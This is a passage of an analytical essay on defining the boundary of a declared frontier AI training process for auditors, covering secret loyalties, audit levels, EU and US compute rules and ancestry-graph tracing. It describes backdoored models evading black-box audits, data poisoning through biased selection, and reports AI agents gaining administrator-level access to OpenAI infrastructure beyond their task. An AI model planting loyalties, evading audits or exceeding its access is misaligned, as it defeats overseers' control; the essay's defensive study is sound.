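# Which runs and checkpoints belong in a declared frontier AI training process

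## What a declared training process is and why its boundary matters

A declared training process is the set of training runs, saved models, data and later changes that an AI developer declares to outside auditors as having produced a particular model. If the auditors check this declaration and find it accurate and complete to some stated standard, they can sign an attestation saying so. Governments, customers and the public then no longer have to take the developer's word for how the model was made. The idea mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which governments and companies now use for sensitive work.

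Any declaration needs a boundary between what the developer must list and what it may leave out. That boundary isn't easy to draw, because a frontier model comes from more than one training job.

### How a frontier model is made

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts with a large network whose numerical parameters, called weights, are random, and adjusts them step by step so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing. Much of this text is public. Anthropic, for example, pretrains its Claude models on text from across the internet, including personal websites and blog posts. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding. In the later stages, called post-training, engineers train the model on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks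 and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The company then tests the model and releases it.

Each stage consists of one or more runs. A run is one continuous training job that starts from given weights and data and produces new weights. During a run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Engineers can restart from a checkpoint after a crash. Two teams can also start from the same checkpoint and train it in different directions, which is called branching.

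Researchers run many experiments outside the main line to find out which data and methods work, then use the successful ones in the main line. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes developers as keeping portfolios of models, including checkpoints, post-training variants, internal research models, preview builds for partners, and versions fine-tuned for single customers. Some of the strongest models are never sold. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best product, and no plan to release it. Unreleased models can still generate training data for models that customers use.

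A developer can also change how a model behaves after release. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models showed weaknesses in conversations about suicide and in child safety, the company responded mainly by updating the system prompt on its chat site, and deferred training fixes to future releases.

### Secret loyalties and who might plant them

Secret loyalties are the form of tampering that makes this urgent. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company itself. Someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose, which distinguishes it from goals that a model picks up by accident in training. Outputs alone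 rarely show whether a loyalty was deliberate. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and an outside observer could not have known whether anybody had intended this.

The summary of Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two dimensions along which such loyalties vary. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. The loyalty may activate on a trigger the attacker chose in advance, or the model may continuously assess whether to act on it. Action-space breadth is the range of actions the model can take once the loyalty is active, from one fixed act to anything it predicts would help. A coding assistant that inserts the same flaw whenever it encounters a certain word is narrow on both dimensions. An assistant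 that checks every conversation for opportunities and chooses its own methods is broad on both, and whether current methods could produce one is an open question.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. These groups overlap, since an intelligence service can recruit an employee. An outsider can put poisoned text on public web pages but cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so tampering with it generally requires inside access, and an insider can also find out what the filters screen for. Banerjee and Aarne are especially worried about executives, who can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may have influence over the internal review.

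They also count AI systems among the possible attackers, since a model with goals of its own might tamper with its successor's training, though they thought models at the time could not do this. The access this would require, at least, no longer looks far-fetched. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that AI agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and had reached credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI attributed this to the agents' attempts to complete cybersecurity tests. Those attempts are very different from planting a loyalty, but an agent trying to plant one would want much the same credentials.

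Tampering by an executive is a particular problem for declarations. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a loyalty hidden from everyone with a legitimate interest, including the developer. That developer is a victim, perhaps of one engineer, and has every reason to declare fully. But if the chief executive did the tampering, the person answerable for the declaration has something to hide. An audit that accepts the company's records as honest can help against the engineer but does little against the chief executive.

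### Why auditors want evidence about the process

Auditors could test a finished model without examining how it was made. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried this on models of up to 32 billion parameters that they had trained to have a narrow loyalty. The models encouraged users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician when a particular condition held, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. In new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time.

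Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking at the weights, and varied how much the auditor knew beforehand. The auditor found nothing when told only that a secret loyalty might exist, and still found nothing when also told the condition that triggered it. Once the auditor knew which politician the model served, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts, and the other techniques in at most 13%.

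Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how concerning each conversation was in a random sample of the training data. The model picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely as their share fell.

The experiment used small models and short audits, with thirty answers per technique at each level of knowledge and twenty more automated audits. A serious audit of a frontier model would run longer and could examine the weights. Banerjee and Aarne think such white-box methods can often detect backdoors (behaviours set off by a hidden trigger) that questioning misses, though the methods are expensive on large models and an attacker can design around them. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), is more hopeful about questioning and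 guesses that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. But he also says that audits would find it very hard to catch loyalties activated by a password, and the loyalty in the experiment is closer to that kind because its condition is narrow, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Testing has a fair chance of catching a secret loyalty only if it shows itself often.

Reading the data is also not enough by itself. Banerjee and Aarne point to research in which poisoned examples looked harmless even to a checker that knew exactly what the attack was. An auditor learns little from the content of such data and has to ask where each batch came from, which model generated it and who approved its use. The auditor might find those answers in a record of the process, but not in the finished model.

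### Davidson's three plans

How much a record helps depends on what else the developer has secured, and Davidson describes three plans. Under Plan A, the company tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way, prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or instructions, and runs alignment audits, which test the trained model for hidden or unwanted goals. Plan B keeps the audits and the protection against swapping but doesn't track the data. Plan C includes only the audits.

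In January 2026 Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C. An attacker at such a company does not need to poison anything, because it is easier to train a disloyal copy separately and substitute it for the audited model. An attestation about the audited model would then be true but would not cover the model in use. At least one company has since moved towards Plan B. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had by October 2026 built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights.

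Davidson expects Plan B to fall short eventually and regards Plan A as the lasting solution. He thinks companies will probably have adopted Plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering. This is the weakest part of what Forethought labels a rough research note, because someone might already have compromised the AI that builds the tracking system.

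Plan A also leaves unclear which data the company should track. It covers "all the data that goes into training a model", but a developer might average its model's weights with those of an experimental model, or train its model on answers that an unreleased model wrote. Davidson's note does not specify whether the data used to train those other models counts, and nobody can write a declaration without deciding this.

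### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues, more than forty people from universities, research institutes and auditing organisations, have made the most detailed proposal for who would do the checking. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

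The auditors would look at the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware and how that hardware is allocated, and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues insist on this because an audit can show that a flagship product is well controlled while missing a riskier model elsewhere in the company, which they call portfolio blindness. They want auditors to have access to checkpoint histories, training documentation, training-run logs and compute accounts, in which an auditor compares the computing power a company declares with what its machines logged. This comparison may matter most for a declaration, because a run missing from the list still used hardware time.

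Audits would come in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Length and depth | Can it detect undisclosed training runs? | Rough cost | Feasible when (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, mostly querying one system from outside | No | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | No | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
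| AAL-3, high | Several years, with access to all weights and continuous monitoring | Major ones, given adequate compute accounts | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, on the assumption that the company may be lying, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Yes, as far as the verification technology reaches | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

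Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to meet at least AAL-1, and the most advanced few to reach AAL-2 soon. Neither level provides a way to detect a training run that the company does not disclose. An attestation at either level could therefore confirm what a declaration contains but offer little evidence that the declaration is complete.

AAL-3 does better, but Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for it is that there were "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". Such a threshold also sets a boundary, but it does so by size, which is a poor guide to this danger. The loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's experiment came from fine-tuning jobs that are tiny compared with the pretraining of a frontier model.

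### Too narrow and too wide

If a declaration covers only the post-training of the released model, auditors will not look for tampering in pretraining or in experiments whose data later moves into production. Later stages may not remove the damage, since Lamerton and Roger note from earlier research that backdoors can persist through safety training. The declaration could therefore be accurate and the model still compromised. A fixed, public boundary also helps an attacker, who can choose to tamper only with work outside it.

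Declaring everything also fails, but for different reasons. Banerjee and Aarne expect major storage bottlenecks if a model's full history has to be kept, which might mean storing the weights before and after every training step, the computed adjustments, the random seeds and the batch of data. As a rough estimate, a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so saving the weights at each of 100,000 steps would fill 200 petabytes for one run. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that many of the security measures they propose slow developers down enough to keep companies from adopting them. Researchers will run fewer trials if they must document every half-hour trial to an auditor's standard.

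A very long declaration would also make tampering harder for auditors to find. If it lists 10,000 runs, one of which has been tampered with, and the auditors have time to closely examine only 50 chosen at random, they have a 1 in 200 chance of examining the tampered run. Auditors at AAL-2 work from samples that they assume are representative. That assumption is reasonable for sloppiness, which tends to spread through a company, but sabotage may be confined to a single place.

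As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to publish a declaration of this kind, so there is little practice to learn from. The evaluation organisation METR saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but the report it reviewed was an argument about risk and did not include an inventory of runs. Anthropic also ran an oversight process over a sample of its post-training data. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company stopped doing this routinely in 2026 because the process found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching. The process looked for egregious conflicts, detectable by Claude itself, with the company's published principles for Claude, so its clean result is weak evidence against well-hidden tampering.

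The nearest thing to a declared record is a goal in the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to establish "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and to have AI search them for signs that insiders, attackers or the models themselves have manipulated training. It describes the records as being for its own monitoring and does not commit to giving them to an auditor. Someone will also have to decide what counts as "critical", for example whether it includes an abandoned experiment whose data another team later reused.

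## What existing laws count as part of a model's training

The European Union, California and New York all put extra duties on developers of the largest models. Their laws identify these models by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. A FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. Calculating the total requires deciding which runs to include, so each law contains a boundary that a declaration could borrow, though it was drawn for a different purpose.

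The EU has the most detailed rules on what counts as training. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models in capability. Its provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act describes only briefly what training includes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a fuller interpretation. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

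### Where a model's life begins

The European Commission concedes that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and model merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it defines a model's lifecycle broadly. The lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run and includes all later development by the same provider or on its behalf, before or after release. Fine-tuned versions and retrained updates therefore count as the same model. Different rules apply when an outside company modifies the model.

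Several duties apply throughout this lifecycle, including one that resembles a declaration. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model's architecture, its training process, the data for training and testing, and the computing resources and energy used. They must give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, but only if the office asks, and no outside auditor signs it.

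The European Commission starts a model's lifecycle at the large pretraining run, which is less useful for a declaration than its broad view of what comes afterward. In a footnote, it describes this run as the one that builds the model's general capabilities and says that smaller experimental runs may come first. Those experiments fall outside the lifecycle. A regulator who wants a clear date from which duties apply can reasonably ignore them, but an auditor looking for tampering has more reason to care, because data and filters chosen in the experiments are part of the pretraining run from its first step.

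The AI Act is harder to apply to unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the European Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. This might cover an internal model that writes training data for a commercial one. If so, the developer would have to provide documentation for both models, but the internal model's training would not become part of the commercial model's training under that reading.

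### What goes into the total

In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission says it wants providers to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities" when they check a model against the 10²⁵ threshold. The annex gives examples but no complete list, because methods change too fast for one.

Any computation that directly changes the model's weights counts. So does training other models whose weights the developer merged or averaged into this one, or used as its starting point. Generating synthetic data, meaning data produced by an AI model, counts if the data is not publicly accessible, and the developer must include the compute spent on samples it discarded. If a model generated 100 samples and the developer kept the best 10 for training, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find those 10.

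The exclusions matter more for a declaration. Providers may leave out:

- testing that does nothing to improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- exploratory research that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data;
- the training of parent models used in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
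- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

Rejected samples count as part of a model's training if the developer kept others from the same effort. An experiment does not count if it failed outright and the developer discarded its results. The distillation rule exempts the training of the parent model, but not the compute the parent uses to generate private training data for the student.

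The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), says that under the guidelines a distilled model takes on the compute of the original, which conflicts with the annex. The confusion is understandable because a provider that distils its own model is arguably still developing the same model under the lifecycle rule. The Commission could therefore treat the original and the distilled model as one model for documentation but leave the original's training out of the distilled model's compute total.

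Providers can estimate total training compute in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half of peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The other method uses the model's design. For many language models, the total is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of text). A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would therefore take about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%.

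These rules appear to be unchanged since July 2025. The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) showed no revised version in May 2026, and the Commission's Swedish page still had the 2025 text in late August. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the 2025 content, so the dates are probably a mistake. It also summarises the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026, and lists no change to how compute is counted.

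On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information.

### Three rules from the Joint Research Centre study

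The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, also asked outside experts how to count compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) answered in *Training Compute Thresholds* with three rules, which are their own views and not the Commission's.

The first is inclusion by default. A developer counts every computation that directly updates the final model's weights, and also computation that produces inputs tailored to the model's current state, such as self-play. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go through self-play, choosing each move by searching ahead took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from that move took only about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only weight updates would have missed nearly all of this computation. Erben and colleagues exclude anything that a developer could reuse to train other models, such as an ordinary dataset.

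Erben and colleagues' second rule requires two estimates of the computing used, one from the hardware and one from the model's design. In data from the research group Epoch AI, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean, which is about 18% above the lower estimate in a typical case. Their annex uses the harmonic mean instead, which gives nearly the same result at this gap. A large mismatch would suggest that the developer had left something out, since hardware estimates usually include all the computing, whatever the developer calls it.

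The third rule lets developers skip detailed tracking of small operations if these together use less than 20% of the total training compute. Erben and colleagues rounded this figure up from the 18%, reasoning that nobody can usefully measure anything smaller than the measurement error. A regulator could still ask for an account of a particular technique if it had concerns about risk.

The two approaches agree on much, as the table shows, but they part ways over material that one model makes for another.

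| Ingredient | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the released model | Counts | Counts |
| Training of models merged into it | Counts | Counts, with a shared base model counted once |
| Several existing models used as its starting point | All count | Only the largest counts |
| Private synthetic text, including rejected samples | Counts | Does not count |
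| Running a teacher to get probabilities for the student | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
| Training the teacher | Does not count | Does not count if the teacher is frozen |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | Does not count if the reward model is frozen |
| Exploratory runs and abandoned branches | Do not count | Do not count |

Both leave out the training of a frozen teacher, meaning one whose weights don't change while the student learns, but they disagree about whether to count the compute used to run it. Erben and colleagues count the compute a teacher uses to supply its probabilities for each possible next word, but not the compute it uses to write ordinary text for the student, because another model could learn from that text too. They acknowledge a tension with the AI Act, which has a recital that lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.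 They also point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it, and that counting only text made in-house would favour companies that buy theirs.

Erben and colleagues suggest that when a developer builds a model from several existing ones, only the largest should count. Ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would then add 10²⁵ to the total instead of 10²⁶. They accept that a developer could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing it. That risk is tolerable in a rule about capability, but a declaration that used the same shortcut would omit nine of the ten original models.

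### California and New York

The American definitions are much shorter. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Earlier operations still count when a developer continues training the same weights, so a developer can't get below the threshold by splitting training into stages or renaming the result. The definition has no clause on teacher models, synthetic data or experiments.

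SB 53 does cover unreleased models through its rules on internal use. The largest developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, and send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks. These duties concern what an internal model might do, so a company could meet them without recording which later models learned from that model.

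The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from such a model, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. An amendment in March 2026 removed the distillation clause and brought the definition close to California's.

Legislators wrote the dropped clause to decide which models the law covered, but it would also have been useful to auditors. To apply it, a company would have had to keep track of whether a student model had a frontier model as its teacher. Those records would have included very little about how the teacher was made, and the clause would not have applied to students that were cheap to train.

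Bills pending in 2026, including the federal FRONTIER Act and California's Assure Act, would add outside audits. Whether those audits could detect secret loyalties depends largely on how much of a company's internal development the law lets auditors examine. If an audit law adopted SB 53's description of training, an auditor could follow it exactly and never ask about an unreleased teacher model.

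### Why a compute rule makes a poor boundary

All these definitions use compute as a stand-in for capability. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable measure for now, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily. It may well be suitable for deciding which companies should face extra duties. That reasoning doesn't extend to secret loyalties, which change what a model tries to do without necessarily making it more capable.

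A loyalty can also take very little compute to train, as Lamerton and Roger's small fine-tuning jobs showed. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with a trillion parameters on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. By the 6 × P × D formula, this takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10²⁶ training total. That is as much computing as one H100 chip does in about 33 hours at half its peak speed. Ten thousand conversations may not be enough to plant a loyalty in a model that large, but a step of this size would not show up in any total that is allowed to be off by 30%.

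Erben and colleagues give a real example of how little compute an influential step can take. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model with direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts its weights to favour the better one. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, against 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. The 20% allowance on a model of that size is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for 16,000 such steps. They acknowledge the problem, noting that post-training methods that use little compute can greatly improve particular capabilities. They propose letting the regulator ask about a technique that worries it. This works for well-known techniques, but the regulator won't know to ask about a step that an insider has hidden.

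Some of the compute rules' exclusions would be dangerous in a declaration, however little compute the excluded work used. Scores from a reward model determine which answers a model learns to give during reinforcement learning, so anyone who can bias the reward model can influence the model's aims. The compute rules ignore the training of both reward models and teacher models. Whether a student model can pick up its teacher's hidden traits has to be tested by experiment and can't be determined from a compute total. Evaluations are mostly harmless, but they are no longer purely diagnostic once a developer uses the scores to choose which checkpoint to release.

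Erben and colleagues leave out synthetic text because a developer can reuse it for other models. This test gives the wrong result when the goal is to find tampering. Reuse is then a reason to look harder, since one corrupted dataset could affect every model trained on it.

The European Commission's exclusion for research is the one most worth keeping. It covers experiments that improve a model only through lessons learnt by humans. An experiment is unlikely to pass on a hidden goal if its only output is a researcher's conclusion that one learning rate works better than another. The exclusion should end when weights, data or code also leave the experiment. It is also harder to apply when AI agents run the experiments and write the resulting code, because a human may have learnt very little before the change goes into production.

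There is still a case for borrowing from these laws, because large developers already have to make the calculations and using the same terms would save them work. What the laws count is also a sensible minimum for a declaration, which should include merged weights, starting weights, later fine-tuning and privately generated data. But the drafters chose the exclusions by considering how much the work adds to capability, so the exclusions should not be treated as a judgement that the excluded work is safe.

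### The objection about discarded data

Industry objects even to the minimum, arguing that it is impractical to track synthetic data that a developer generates and then discards. Different teams may produce such data in many small jobs, and keeping records on material that nobody used can look like a waste of effort. In the European Commission's example, nine samples in ten never reach the model.

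This is a fairly weak objection to counting compute. A developer can estimate the compute used on rejected samples without a record of each one. If it knows that a job kept one sample in ten, it can multiply the compute used for the kept samples by ten to get the total, or it can take the chip-hours for the whole job. The 30% margin allows for rough figures. Estimating is harder for old datasets whose makers kept no record of the job, and the developer may have to guess.

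A declaration would require different information, since an auditor has little use for the FLOP figure. Besides the origin and approval of each batch, the developer would have to record the generating model's instructions and the filter that chose the samples, with one entry per job regardless of how many samples it produced. Storing the rejected text is also cheaper than it sounds. At about four bytes per token, nine trillion rejected tokens take up 36 terabytes, the same as 18 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. The main difficulty is getting every team to record its jobs in the same way, and the industry's complaint about this deserves to be taken seriously. A developer could reduce the burden by keeping a random sample of the rejects and recording only those jobs whose output went into a production model.

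Discarding all the rejected samples would deprive an auditor of some evidence. A biased filter can shape a model even when every sample it keeps looks harmless, because the bias is in which samples it keeps. To detect that bias, an auditor needs to compare the 10 samples that were kept with at least some of the 90 that were rejected.

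## Drawing the boundary by tracing a model's ancestors

A biased filter can change a model using very little compute and without passing on any weights. To catch such a filter, a developer has to declare whatever influenced the model. It can find those influences if it records its development as a directed graph. The nodes are mainly runs and checkpoints, plus the datasets, code and decisions that went into them. An arrow from one node to another means the first fed the second. A model's ancestors are the runs, checkpoints and models with a path of arrows leading to it, and the boundary goes around them.

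Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) drew such a graph in *Project Greenhouse* to show that a search-ranking model they had trained from scratch did not depend on anyone's unpublished work. They represent each computation as a hyperedge, an arrow that can have several inputs. Fine-tuning takes pretrained weights M₁ and a training set S₁ and produces new weights M₂, so they write it as {M₁, S₁} → {M₂}. An ablation that removes a dataset is an arrow with one fewer input. Lin and colleagues call a model fully open only if everything upstream of it is public. Replacing "public" with "declared" in their definition gives a boundary that includes everything upstream of the model.

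Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, come closer to what an auditor needs. They define traceability as the ability to list and verify all of an artifact's ancestors and descendants, and they find that AI systems lack it. They blame this partly on the existing frameworks for signed software records, such as SLSA and in-toto, which they say are designed for products with one parent and steps that give the same result when repeated. A merged or distilled model has several parents, and repeating a training run gives slightly different weights. The criticism about parents seems a little harsh, since SLSA's format can list many dependencies for one product, but the one about repeatability is correct.

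Neither work specifies which runs a developer should declare to an auditor. The five kinds of arrow below, the tracing procedure that combines them, and the worked example are new, but build on this research. No laboratory or standards body appears to use this approach.

### Five kinds of arrow

The weights that come out of a run depend on the weights it started from, the data, any scores it received, and the program with its settings and machines. People also decide whether to start the run and which result to keep. These four inputs and the human decisions are five kinds of arrow in the graph of a model's ancestors, and any kind that the declaration leaves out becomes a side channel.

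Ancestry is easiest to trace through weights. A run that starts from a checkpoint has that checkpoint as a parent, and a merge has a parent for every model in the average. Auditors can partly check these links without relying on the developer's records. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score, computed from the weights alone, that separated a model's fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from independently trained models. The score works only between models of compatible design and can't show which of two relatives came first. It also grouped distilled models with the unrelated ones. A student never receives its teacher's weights, so a check on weights will not find the teacher.

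A separate kind of arrow links a model to any other model that wrote or selected its training data. Selection alone can have large effects. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that choosing which examples to keep from an ordinary dataset can give a model particular preferences, a different persona, or a habit of answering in a language that the kept examples never use. The same selection worked on models with different architectures. An AI rater that reads examples one at a time, like the one Lamerton and Roger used, would probably find nothing wrong with any of them. The developer therefore has to declare the model that selected the data.

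Grades can carry a trait too, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case. The reward used to train models for an optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen the personality. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI found many such mentions in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

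OpenAI thinks that reusing earlier models' answers as training data helped the habit spread. GPT-5.5 also began training before the company had found the cause, so the case doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the grades from that of the reused answers. It does show how slow tracing can be without a ready-made graph. OpenAI saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 but linked it to the personality only after launching GPT-5.4 several months later, even though users could see the habit.

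For code and settings, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a run's record should contain:

- dataset versions and how the run sampled from them;
- training scripts and the software environment;
- settings such as the learning rate and random seeds;
- the type of chip and its driver;
- start and end times, and identifying codes for the logs and output files.

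They would have the developer sign the record and tie it to the exact file that the run produced, so that nobody could attach a good record to a different model. Their position paper has no results yet, but the list is sensible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that even routine settings can matter, since a new retry policy in the software that collects data can change a dataset's contents even if the sources and the training code stay the same.

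The last kind of ancestor is a human choice. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers log approvals for large training runs, waivers for particular data sources and decisions to release, alongside the technical record. Cesarano and Monperrus include such decisions as nodes in the graph, because changing a test threshold can change which checkpoint ships even when the training inputs stay the same. Most ablations influence a model only through a choice that a researcher makes after learning from the experiment. The declaration should list the choice and who made it, but the developer need not trace the experiments behind it. The European Commission's compute rules similarly exclude research that contributes only what people learn from it.

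### The tracing procedure

Tracing relies on fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different code. The developer then works backwards:

1. It takes the fingerprint of the weights it actually serves to customers. Companies often compress a model before they serve it, which changes its behaviour slightly while the name stays the same.
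2. It finds the run, merge or conversion that produced those weights, adds this to the declaration, and lists everything that went in, under each of the five kinds of arrow.
3. It stops at any ancestor that an auditor has already attested, if the fingerprints match. It also stops at any outside artifact with a fixed fingerprint, such as a public dataset. Freshly drawn random weights have no ancestors, so tracing ends there as well.
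4. It records code by version and decisions by the person responsible, and goes no further along those arrows.
5. It returns to step 2 for every remaining input, until none are left. Where a record is missing, it declares the gap.

In graph terms, the declaration is the smallest set of nodes that contains the released weights and, for each member that isn't a stopping point, every node with an arrow into it.

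Software developers already do something similar. Under SLSA's *Verification summary*, a standard format for reporting checks on software, a verifier either checks each dependency and its dependencies in turn, or matches the dependency's fingerprint to one already verified. The software producer can keep the details of its process confidential and publish only the outcome. An AI developer could likewise show auditors the full graph and give the public a signed summary.

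*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) applied the idea to weights. A developer who starts from existing weights must supply an earlier proof for them, and one who claims to have started from random weights must pass a statistical test that they look random. The auditor then repeats selected training steps and checks that the results are close enough to the recorded ones. Because the chances of passing multiply along the chain, an honest developer with a 98% chance of passing for each run would have about a 92% chance over four runs, so long ancestries will produce some false alarms.

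Cryptography may eventually replace part of this work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that a fine-tuned model was trained from public starting weights, using a declared program and a dataset whose fingerprint the developer had fixed. Generating the proof takes about 17 to 31 seconds per training step, and checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. But the method covers only fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a model, so auditors will need ordinary records for most links in a model's ancestry.

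Developers have to make those records at the time, since nobody can recover a run's history by training the model again. This looks feasible. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that further trained the DeepSeek-V4 models, recorded each of five stages from continued pretraining to evaluation. It kept one copy beside the files and another in a central registry, so the history survives if the registry fails. AI can also help with the tracing. *OpenDataArena* (2025) used a team of AI agents to follow public post-training datasets back through their sources, and people checked the results.

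The rule about outside artifacts needs more care, because a fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed but not whether it was safe to begin with. Lin and colleagues admit that deciding where to stop tracing takes judgement. They stop at datasets that researchers commonly accept, because tracing a web corpus back to the millions of people who wrote it would be absurd. That suits their purpose of letting others reproduce the model. But a popular dataset is an attractive target for attackers, so auditors should treat it as identified but not yet checked for safety.

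The fingerprint is useful if somebody later finds a problem. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but according to Cesarano and Monperrus no software connected the dataset to those models. A developer with a graph could have followed the arrows forward from the dataset to list its own affected models.

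A laboratory cannot fingerprint some outside models. If it buys training answers from another company's online model, it never sees the weights, and the seller may change them without notice. The laboratory can only fingerprint the answers it received and record the model's name and the date.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory pretrains a model in run P and continues its pretraining in run C. Three teams fine-tune copies of the result in runs S1, S2 and S3, and an engineer averages the three sets of weights. After releasing the averaged model, the laboratory corrects a fault with a short fine-tuning run, the hotfix H, and now serves the resulting weights.

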